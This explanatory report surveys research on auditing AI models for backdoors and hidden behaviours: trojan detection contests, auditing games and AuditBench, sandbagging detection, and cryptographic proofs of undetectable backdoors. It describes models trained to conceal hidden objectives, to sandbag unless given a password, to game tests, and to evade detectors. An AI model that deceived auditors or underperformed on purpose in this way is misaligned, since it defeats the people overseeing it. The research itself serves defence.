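IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to detect backdoors, also called trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations use third-party models. Teams from universities and companies wrote detectors, and evaluators ran the detectors on models withheld from the teams. The programme also published datasets, which gave the teams some idea of what to expect.

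The teams mainly used weight analysis, which has trouble with large models, and trigger inversion, which works backwards from the model to an input that makes it misbehave. Trigger inversion takes far more computing power than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew larger.

The programme also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. A model whose training images always show cows on grass may learn to rely on the grass, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger. An inspector who finds a string that makes a model misbehave therefore can't conclude that the supplier planted it.

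Reese and colleagues describe large language models as "a security crisis". They think traditional detection is computationally infeasible because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. They also warn that detectors developed for images often fail on text, and that nobody can yet remove a trojan and be certain the model is clean.

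### Strings that work and triggers that someone planted

Two public contests tested whether entrants could recover the triggers in language models. For the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers fine-tuned Pythia, an open-weight model, to contain 1,000 trojans, with ten triggers for each of 100 target outputs. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, who took part, describe the task in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024). Entrants had the model's weights, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

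The organisers ranked entries by the average of two scores, each ranging from 0 to 1. Recall measured how closely the entrant's strings matched the planted triggers, using BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. REASR measured how closely the model's output matched the target when the model received the entrant's string.

Entrants could make the model produce the target output but recovered hardly any of the planted triggers, with a best recall of around 0.16. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one entrant's best run scored 0.987 on REASR and 0.167 on recall. Sentences sampled at random from text resembling the known triggers scored 0.14 on recall, because short strings often share a few words by chance. Three baseline search methods did worse than the random sentences.

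The near-perfect REASR is much less useful to an inspector than it sounds. Finding a string that produces the target output is weak evidence of a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues' searches turned up jailbreaks instead of triggers. The entrants also knew the target outputs, which a regulator would not.

*Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that narrows the vocabulary, searches for candidate triggers, and then checks them in a separate step. This step tests each candidate with reworded prompts and small disturbances to see whether it behaves like a planted trigger or just an adversarial string. The researchers found this step critical when they tried the method on models from TrojAI and from a contest held in 2024.

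The 2024 contest had better results, partly because the entrants had more help. Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) fine-tuned five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to answer harmful requests whenever a secret string came at the end. The entrants knew this and had to find the five strings. They had the weights, the training data without the strings, and a reward model, a separate model that scores how safe an answer is. A month before the deadline, the organisers also revealed that the strings had no spaces and that some were readable English.

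The organisers added up the five models' average safety scores, with a lower total meaning more harmful answers. The total was 12.0 with no string and −37.7 with the planted strings. The best of the 12 valid entries reached −33.4.

Krystof Mitka, who came second, recovered one planted string, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. On the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, the winning team found a string that shared no tokens with the planted one but made the answers even more harmful. Ranking the strings only by how badly the model behaved would have put the wrong string above the planted one.

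Both leading entries compared the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. All five models came from the same original, so a token whose embedding differed greatly in one model was probably part of that model's trigger. For four of the models, the winning team narrowed the search from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. In one model, the tokens "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" would complete the trigger phrase.

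This is a form of model diffing, with the other four models as references. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender is unlikely to have such closely related models to compare. They also poisoned a quarter of the training examples to make the backdoors strong. An attacker could remove the signal by keeping the embeddings unchanged during fine-tuning, as Khilar did. None of the entrants relied solely on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers, so the contest didn't test how well it works alone.

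### A model with a hidden objective

In the trojan contests, entrants knew roughly what the hidden behaviour was. Auditing games usually remove this advantage. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025 by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known game of this kind. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that developers use in training, and to conceal this. Four human teams investigated the model, according to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), and three found the hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a copy of the model for other researchers to practise on.

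Three out of four is encouraging, but four teams are too few to show much about which tools work. People can't play the game again once they know the answer, so Anthropic repeated it with AI agents, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes. The agents could talk to the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. One agent used an interpretability tool to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by asking the model questions.

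A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. It often failed because it settled too early on a wrong idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The developers had used this game while building the agents, so success on a new model might be lower. In a separate test, an agent that held hundreds of conversations with each model found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person still had to read many suspicious-looking transcripts.

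Anthropic found that interpretability and semantic search, which finds training examples related to a given idea, were key to winning the auditing game. A buyer usually has no training data to search, so would probably succeed less often than the agents did.

### AuditBench and the case for prompting

Testing one model cannot show which tools work in general, so researchers connected with Anthropic built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others depend on the context, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which is close to what a government might fear from a foreign model. The main set of models was based on Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters.

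The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It was told that each model had a planted behaviour, but not what it was. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

The best tools changed how the agent prompted the model. With text completion, the model continues a plain document instead of answering a user. With user sampling, it writes the user's next message. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. These tools helped only when a second language model wrote varied prompts for them.

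| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

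The success rates are based on lenient scoring. A regulator who made ten accusations about a model, nine of them false, would have little credibility. There were also no clean models, so the agent never had to conclude that a model had nothing hidden in it.

White-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, did not beat the best prompting tools on any kind of model. The researchers tested five: sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, a model that describes activations in words, and the logit lens, which translates activations in the middle of a model into likely next words. Averaged over all 56 models, the five tools left the success rate almost unchanged. Steering towards honesty lowered this average because it often made models output false reports of faults. The other four tools together raised the success rate by roughly 3 percentage points.

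### Models that learned to keep the secret

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. They taught half of the models the behaviour with example conversations, and the other half with 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. They then trained every model not to confess. The milder of two methods used examples in which the model did not confess, and the stronger one, KTO, also penalised confessions.

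For models trained on documents, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% after the milder secrecy training but lowered it by 3.5 points after KTO. For models trained on conversations, the tools made almost no difference after the milder training and lowered the success rate by 3.8 points after KTO.

Prompting tools also had trouble with secrecy, although text completion with a second model still found 82.6% of the behaviours in document-trained models after KTO. For models that had learned from conversations and had KTO, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 tools lowered it. The average success rate across tools was 22.2% for these models, compared with 51.3% for the easiest group.

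Confession rates don't explain this gap. In an earlier account of the same project, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that after KTO the document-trained models confessed about 2% of the time and the conversation-trained ones about 1%. The document-trained models were trained on descriptions of their own behaviour, and a tool that makes a model continue plain documents may elicit those descriptions. A supplier who wanted to hide a behaviour could train only on examples of it, without any such descriptions.

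Training method and data access may help to reconcile AuditBench with Anthropic's earlier finding that interpretability was key. Marks and colleagues had trained their model on documents about its behaviour, and AuditBench's white-box tools worked best on models of that kind. The earlier agents could also search the training data. Someone inspecting an imported model might not have either advantage.

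### Why good evidence does not always help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour, without involving the agent. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the agent hardly used a good tool. When it could use text completion by itself, it never did so in two-thirds of the runs. At other times, a tool distracted it. Some agents read summaries from Petri, a program that holds many test conversations with a model. They questioned the model themselves only about a third as often as agents without Petri, and missed behaviours that those agents usually found.

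The agent could also draw the wrong conclusion from relevant evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. Its sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In another case, the agent read an accurate description of a model becoming more and more enthusiastic and mislabeled the behavior as sycophancy.

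A human expert or a more capable agent might have done better with the same evidence. But the gap is a reason to doubt detection scores from experiments in which nobody has to interpret a tool's output, because even a very accurate probe doesn't help an inspector who doesn't believe its result.

### Asking another model to describe the activations

Activation oracles, models that give written answers to questions about another model's activations, are the newest kind of tool in AuditBench. The researchers ran each model on 50 general prompts, recorded its activations at layer 40, and questioned the oracle five times about every token. They filtered the answers in several stages because the raw output was too long and noisy for the agent.

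Activation oracles were among the best white-box tools. On document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, they beat ordinary chat for eight of the 14 behaviours. The clearest case was a model that argued against AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with sparse autoencoders and 14 with an oracle. But it also found the behaviour in 15 runs with either text completion or prefilling, when a second model wrote the prompts.

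Neither the oracles nor any other white-box tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. An oracle, like a probe, needs a prompt that brings the behaviour out. The general prompts probably never mentioned working at Anthropic, so the activations would have contained little sign of the behaviour.

User sampling found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. When the model wrote messages as the user, the user it portrayed worked at Anthropic, because it was reproducing the kind of user that appeared in its training. Microsoft's scanner uses a similar tendency. User sampling does not work on every model, as Casademunt and colleagues found with Qwen.

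Methods that translate a model's internals into words have been no better at finding realistic triggers, at least in the two studies that Khilar summarises. In one, a model trained to read another model's weights recovered none of 100 triggers. In the other, sparse autoencoders revealed the triggers of toy backdoors but not those of realistic ones.

### Telling bad models from odd ones

The UK AI Security Institute organised a game that was harder in one important respect, because some of the models were harmless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its real ability. A developer could use sandbagging to make a powerful model look weak in a government evaluation. The hidden rule works like a backdoor in reverse, since the model performs well only when a secret password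 is present.

A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to decide which ones were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing how many were. The blue team had the models' weights and a small Llama model that it knew to be clean, but it could not compare the five models with one another. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every harmless one, and present evidence that a referee found clear enough.

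For the first 160 person-hours, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. For the next 80, it could also fine-tune the models.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Imitated a weaker model on most tests unless given a password | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
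| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of the small Llama, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly before fine-tuning and two afterwards. At first it was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. It was suspicious of Yew, which was the model it already trusted plus extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a larger model to perform better, so it mistook ordinary errors for sandbagging.

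These results are worse than coin flips would give on average, but random guessing would get one or none right about 19% of the time. Taylor and colleagues say the game is too small to estimate how often auditors would succeed. The estimates may also be more extreme than the team's real beliefs, since the rules rewarded confidence.

The blue team's prompting gave largely misleading results. Some harmless models improved more than Cedar did when given new prompts, even irrelevant ones such as Bible verses. The same team had raised no false alarms in an easier trial game, where none of the harmless models had odd habits.

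Probes did better. The team trained them to distinguish a model's activations when it played an honest character from its activations when it played a dishonest one. Cedar's scores were clearly raised on many of the tests, more than any other model's. But Baobab's double negatives also set off the probes, as the red team had hoped. The blue team did not know how to correct for this and never trusted the probes enough to rely on them.

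The rules may have favoured probes, because the red team could train its models to fool methods based on outputs but not methods based on activations. A hostile supplier would not follow such a rule. After the game, the researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which revealed some suspicious features, but they could not tell whether a blind team using them would have avoided false alarms.

Fine-tuning was the most successful method. The team trained Cedar on a single correct answer from each test, and its scores rose sharply on the tests where it had been holding back. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak, which would have improved by about 35 percentage points on the hacking challenges. A few harmless models also improved, so a large gain did not prove sandbagging. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a model's full ability, because the training brought it out whether or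 not the model had been hiding anything.

### Using training to expose a hidden behaviour

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, extend this idea to other behaviours. They fine-tune a copy of the suspect on obvious examples of a bad behaviour but let only a small, random share of the weights change. If the model already has the behaviour, it should need little training to show it everywhere. If it doesn't, so few weights may not be enough to learn it. The researchers calculate

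R = (behaviour score with a share of the weights trained) / (behaviour score with all of them trained)

If a model scores 6 out of 10 after limited training and 8 after full training, R is 0.75. A model with the hidden behaviour should have a higher R than a clean one.

The researchers trained five small Qwen models to misbehave when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers, for example by leaving out warnings about obvious dangers. They also trained a clean control for each. Ten prompting attacks, including prefilling and methods closely related to user sampling, failed to distinguish the misbehaving models from the controls. Training 5% of the weights did distinguish them, even though the training examples did not contain the trigger.

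The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen. All seven had gone through KTO, the stronger secrecy training. But the researchers had chosen models that showed their hidden behaviour clearly, so the test was easier than the full benchmark.

They also tried the method on behaviours that nobody had planted. An extensive search by other researchers had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Some behaviours may be easier to learn than others, so comparing several models on the same behaviour gives better evidence. When the researchers compared models on expressing distress, Gemma, which was already known to do so, needed less training than two other models.

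The method's main attraction for a buyer is that it works without knowing the trigger. It does require a guess about the behaviour, but a rough one is enough. An agency worried about insecure code could train a copy of a coding model on obviously insecure programs and compare it with other models of similar size. But Kane and colleagues have not tested their method in a realistic blind audit, and an agency would still have to decide how large a difference in R matters.

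### Who hides the behaviour

The people who build test models tend to know the people who audit them. Samuel Marks of Anthropic co-wrote the papers on the hidden-objectives game, AuditBench and the UK institute's game. In AuditBench, one Claude model wrote the example conversations and another did the auditing, which may have made the behaviours easier to recognise. An intelligence service hiding a behaviour in a model would have more time and money than these researchers, and no reason to choose behaviours that make a good experiment.

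The models in these auditing games were also fairly small, with no more than 70 billion parameters, while Qwen3.5-397B has more than five times as many. Most of the hidden behaviours came from fine-tuning, like most of the planted backdoors described earlier, so there is the same doubt about whether the results apply to behaviours learned in pretraining.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. This would at least bring in attackers who don't work with the auditors. If the organisers included harmless models with unusual behaviour, as Taylor and colleagues did, they could also measure how often auditors accuse an innocent supplier.

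## Mathematical limits on finding backdoors

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can escape every practical test, even when the inspector has all of a model's weights. The proofs for this case mostly cover networks much simpler than a large language model, and they assume the supplier uses cryptography to build the backdoor. They still matter to buyers because they show that no general inspection method can certify a network as clean.

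### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate, but anyone with a secret key can get an application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount. The company could sell this service to applicants.

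The researchers call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For every efficient test T,

P(T flags a backdoored model) − P(T flags an honest model) ≈ 0

If the test T flags 30% of backdoored models, it also flags about 30% of models without backdoors, so an official learns almost nothing from a clean result.

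The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved this, but modern encryption relies on similar assumptions.

### Inspectors with queries and inspectors with weights

The broadest result is about an inspector who can only send inputs to a model and read its answers. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that this inspector has no practical way to find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. The trigger works like a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help the inspector make a new one.

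The weights would not help the inspector trigger this backdoor, but they might reveal that something is wrong. Part of the network has to check the signature, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide that part.

In 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues described "unelicitable" backdoors for transformers, the type of network behind large language models. An inspector cannot trigger these backdoors without a secret key. Kaneko (2026) explains in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the attacker writes such a backdoor directly into the weights instead of teaching it with examples. Microsoft's scanner confirms a backdoor by triggering it, so it could not confirm one of these, but the backdoor may still be visible in the weights.

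Goldwasser and colleagues' result for inspectors who can see the weights is stronger but much narrower. It covers networks with one hidden layer, in which the first-layer weights are random and only the output layer is trained. The proof works for two versions, one that applies a cosine to the hidden values and one that replaces negative values with zero. The proof for the cosine version assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve.

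The inspector in this proof can see the weights, the training data and the random numbers the trainer used. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. This backdoor's weakness is that anyone who sees one triggered input alongside the original can work out how to trigger others.

### Deeper networks

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved a similar result for networks with many layers in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that turns a long list of numbers into a shorter one. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences between their inputs too much. The network's inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses.

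This backdoor lets an attacker change any input substantially while the model's output stays almost the same. For example, a system could treat two different images as nearly identical. Networks of this kind without the backdoor also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The attacker knows in advance which change to make, so the weights can look normal.

Even a test with unlimited computing power can barely detect this backdoor. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the difference between the two probabilities above is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. With n = 1,000,000 and m = 100, this bound is 0.01, so a test that flags 5% of honest models would flag at most about 6% of backdoored ones.

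The guarantee is much weaker for the small network that the researchers trained on pictures of clothing. Its first layer turned 784 numbers into 256, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57, and they have not calculated how detectable the backdoor is at that size. In separate tests on single layers, they estimated that their backdoor was about a billion times stronger than search algorithms could achieve without the key. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors this strong fall outside their proof, though they think efficient tests might still miss them.

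A large language model does not meet these conditions, because its developers normally train the first layer along with the rest. Other researchers have an undetectability result for some language models that relies on obfuscation, which rewrites a program to conceal how it works without changing its behavior. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this approach is far from practical, and even the honest models in the proof have to contain obfuscated programs. A buyer who found an obfuscated program in a chatbot would have good reason to question its purpose.

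*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026) tries to extend the theory to modern image classifiers. It gives a proof for an idealised setting, and in its experiments, methods that examine the weights failed to find the backdoor. A full proof would probably need a mathematical description of the weights that ordinary training produces, which nobody has. Without one, inspectors also cannot say exactly what weights without a backdoor should look like.

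### When the defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, looked for conditions under which defence is possible. They studied a game about models that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses what typical inputs look like and picks an honest model f from some class of models.
2. A typical input x*, drawn at random, becomes the trigger.
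3. The attacker picks a backdoored model f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of typical inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random typical input or f* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender has access to the suspicious input, as an alarm on a deployed model would. Christiano and colleagues chose this setting because the 2022 result had already shown that a backdoor can be undetectable to a defender without the input. They made the trigger random because an attacker who could choose it would win too easily.

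With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of winning is roughly

max(1/2, 1 − c·d·ε)

where c stands for a constant that the theorem does not pin down. The VC dimension d measures how flexible the class of models is, as the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible combination. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one typical input in a million, d·ε is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If it affects one input in 100, d·ε is 10 and the guarantee disappears.

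The defender wins by training new models on the suspect model's answers to small random samples of typical inputs, then comparing their answers on the input in question with the suspect's. A small sample will probably miss a rare backdoor, so the new models tend to answer as a model without the backdoor would. If most of them disagree with the suspect, the defender flags the input. A rare backdoor is therefore easier to catch in this game, although it is harder to find before purchase.

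The general version of this defence takes far too long to run. It is efficient if the class of models is easy to learn from examples. But Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, assuming one-way functions and secure obfuscation. Large neural networks can implement such circuits, so the theory offers no general guarantee for them. A real attacker can also choose the trigger, which the game does not allow.

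A much faster defence exists for decision trees, which apply a series of tests to the input to reach an answer. The defender counts the tests applied to an input and flags it if the number is unusually high. This works when inputs are uniformly random, because a branch that affects very few inputs has to be deep. The defence resembles interpretability in that the defender looks at how the model reached its answer.

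An example by Thomas Read shows why this may be hard to extend to other models. He found two logical formulas that contain the same backdoor and behave identically. With 31 yes-or-no inputs, one formula has a component that switches on for only about one in a billion combinations of inputs. In the other, every component regularly receives every combination of values. Searching for components that are almost never active would therefore find the backdoor in the first formula but not in the second.

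### Why poisoning is easier to defend against

The attackers in the undetectability proofs tamper with random numbers or choose the weights directly. An attacker who only poisons training data has less power. Kaneko proved that if a model can learn the rule for recognising triggers from poisoned data, a defender can learn it with the same training procedure. The defender also needs the model's weights and as many examples as the attacker used, each correctly labelled as a trigger or not. Poisoning therefore can't give a model a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

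Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the theorem. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the secret rule improved together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard to learn.

This would help a company that had recorded many triggered prompts after an attack, but it would help a buyer much less, because a buyer has no examples of triggers. Kaneko also notes that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from detecting a backdoor. The theorem is more reassuring about strangers who plant documents on the web than about a supplier, who can do more than poison the training data.

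Khilar describes the triggers found in fine-tuned weights as a practical instance of Kaneko's claim. The connection is fairly loose, because Khilar's method used no examples of triggers. The attacker who beat that method without sacrificing anything had changed the training objective as well as the data, so Kaneko's theorem does not seem to cover that case.

### From the worst case to a real model

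A proof that some backdoor can escape every efficient test does not show that most will. Detectors have found many of the backdoors that researchers planted by ordinary poisoning, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

The proofs also don't show that a laboratory could hide a backdoor in a large language model without degrading the model. A backdoor that can't be found by querying the model may need little computation, since a network only four layers deep can check some kinds of signature. But the published proofs don't show how to hide that check from someone who reads the weights of an ordinary language model. Khilar notes that researchers have defeated detectors that read activations by training models against them, although in one case this made the model worse at writing database queries.

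The theorems rule out a certificate based on inspection alone. Suppose an agency had an efficient procedure for certifying any network as free of backdoors. On the one-hidden-layer networks from 2022, the procedure would approve honest and backdoored models at almost the same rate, so it could avoid approving backdoored ones only by rejecting almost every model. The agency could limit the procedure to language models, but it would need a proof that these are easier to inspect. This supports the claim in War on the Rocks that nobody can certify a model as clean.

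A certificate could instead rely on evidence about how the supplier trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a supplier could prove cryptographically that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. The buyer would also have to make sure that the random numbers used in training were really random. Producing the proof would take considerably more computation than the training itself. The method suits suppliers that only rent out computing power, but is much harder to apply when the supplier also provides the expertise, as the makers of imported models do.

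### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Suppose it keeps only the last two digits of each result. To add 3 and 5 safely, the user picks a random number, such as 40, and asks the program for 3 + 40, which is 43, and 5 − 40, which is 65 because the program wraps around at 100. The user then asks for 43 + 65, which gives 8. All three answers are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, it will be wrong only about 1% of the time. An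 attacker who had corrupted the answer to 3 + 5 would gain almost nothing, because the user hardly ever asks for that sum directly.

The 2024 paper proves that related methods work when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain other simple functions such as shallow decision trees. The methods need no access to the weights and assume nothing about the supplier's honesty, but they require the task to have the right structure. For example, nobody knows how to split a request for a secure login page into random requests whose answers combine into the right program. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models in the future.

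Another approach is to add different random noise to several copies of an input and average the model's answers. The 2022 paper showed that this can neutralise triggers that change an input only slightly. However, the defender has to know roughly how large that change is, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change.

For language models, the available evidence comes from experiments. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor can suppress others. They propose that developers plant their own backdoors and then train them away, hoping to remove an attacker's at the same time. Removal took only 20 training steps in their experiments. Removing one backdoor seemed to suppress another best when both needed similar changes to the model's activations, so a defender would have to plant backdoors that resemble the attacker's without knowing what those are.

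Further training may do nothing to remove a backdoor if the supplier has prepared for it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the standard method of training. A buyer would notice if training had no effect on any part of the model, but a supplier might try to protect only the part that contains the backdoor.

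Removal does have practical advantages over detection. A company can apply it to every model it imports without accusing any supplier, so false alarms are not a problem. The company can also measure how much removal degrades a model's normal performance, even if it never learns whether the model had a backdoor.

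## Leaks of training data, customer data and credentials

A third-party model's weights can cause three kinds of leak. The model may reproduce private text from its training, capture the data a customer uses to fine-tune it, or send out credentials when it runs as an agent. Interpretability helps less with these leaks than with censorship or hidden triggers. Researchers detect memorised text from a model's output probabilities, and the check that worked best on a leaking agent used its tool calls and conversations, not its weights or activations. Ordinary security measures can also prevent some of these leaks without any inspection of the model.

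### Testing for memorised text

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce text from its training data. Researchers take a passage they know or suspect was in the data, give the model the first part (the prefix), and check whether it continues with the rest (the suffix) word for word. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the prefix and suffix are commonly 50 tokens each.

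A model normally chooses each token partly at random, so it may reproduce a passage on one attempt and not on the next. Researchers can calculate how often it would succeed by multiplying the probabilities of the suffix's tokens, each given all the text before it:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the three tokens of a suffix have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the model will reproduce the suffix 36% of the time. For a 50-token suffix with a probability of 0.9 per token, the probability of reproducing it, p, is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, which is one attempt in 200. If each token had a probability of 0.5 instead, p would be about 10⁻¹⁵. An inspector with the weights can calculate p by running the model once on the whole passage, but an API may not provide the probabilities needed.

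Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published the original study of extracting training data from large language models in 2021. In 2023 they reported that models reproduce more of their training data when they are larger and when they are given longer prefixes.

Most of this work reported average extraction rates, which can hide near-complete memorisation of individual books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books and counted a suffix as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% probability of generating it from the prefix. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection that the books came from, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter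 book. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole text, with a short program supplying the chapter headings.

The Chinese models in the study had memorised less. The researchers could extract about 49% of *The Alchemist*, in 50-token pieces, from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 3.9% from DeepSeek's V1 67B and 5.8% from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. Both companies have since released several newer models, so a buyer would have to repeat the test on them.

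Extraction results for popular books are a poor guide to the risk for private records, because people quote and copy popular books all over the web. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that models from different companies had often memorised the same widely copied passages. A medical record that appears once in the training data is probably much harder to extract. It may also be hard to test for, because someone who knows only a patient's name can't prompt the model with a long prefix from the record, and a short prefix can miss much of what the model has memorised. When the researchers lengthened the prefix from 50 to 800 tokens, the share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that they could extract from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

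### Telling memory from a good guess

A model can produce a real sentence it hasn't memorised, because the sentence is easy to predict or the prompt gives it away. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg et al., 2026) illustrates this with a published method for finding a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. The method worked on Llama 2 13B for a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after Meta had trained the model.

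One recommended check is to score similar text that the model can't have seen, and to claim memorisation only when a passage scores clearly higher. In one experiment, researchers gave the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. With 10-token suffixes, the model correctly continued 7.54% of the older passages, but the false-positive rate calculated from the newer ones was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore have been good guesses. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only match among the newer passages was text that had been in the training data after all.

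An inspector can express the comparison as a probability. If N unseen passages serve as controls, then

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

Suppose a hospital suspects that a developer trained a model on its patients' notes. The hospital scores one of those notes, along with 999 similar notes written after the model's release. If four of the newer notes score at least as high, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. That would be fairly good evidence that the model was trained on that note. But if the hospital tested thousands of notes, some would have p-values that low by chance.

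Even a convincing match may not show which document the developer used. Microsoft trained its Phi 4 model without whole copyrighted books, yet Cooper, Lemley and colleagues extracted a few passages of a copyrighted book from it. In these passages, the book was quoting the Bible, a speech by Barack Obama and other sources that probably appeared elsewhere in the training data. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) reports that some text is easy to extract from a model even though it was not in the training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object to similar claims in other papers because the researchers had not ruled out near-copies in the training data, which for a hospital would be almost as serious as the originals.

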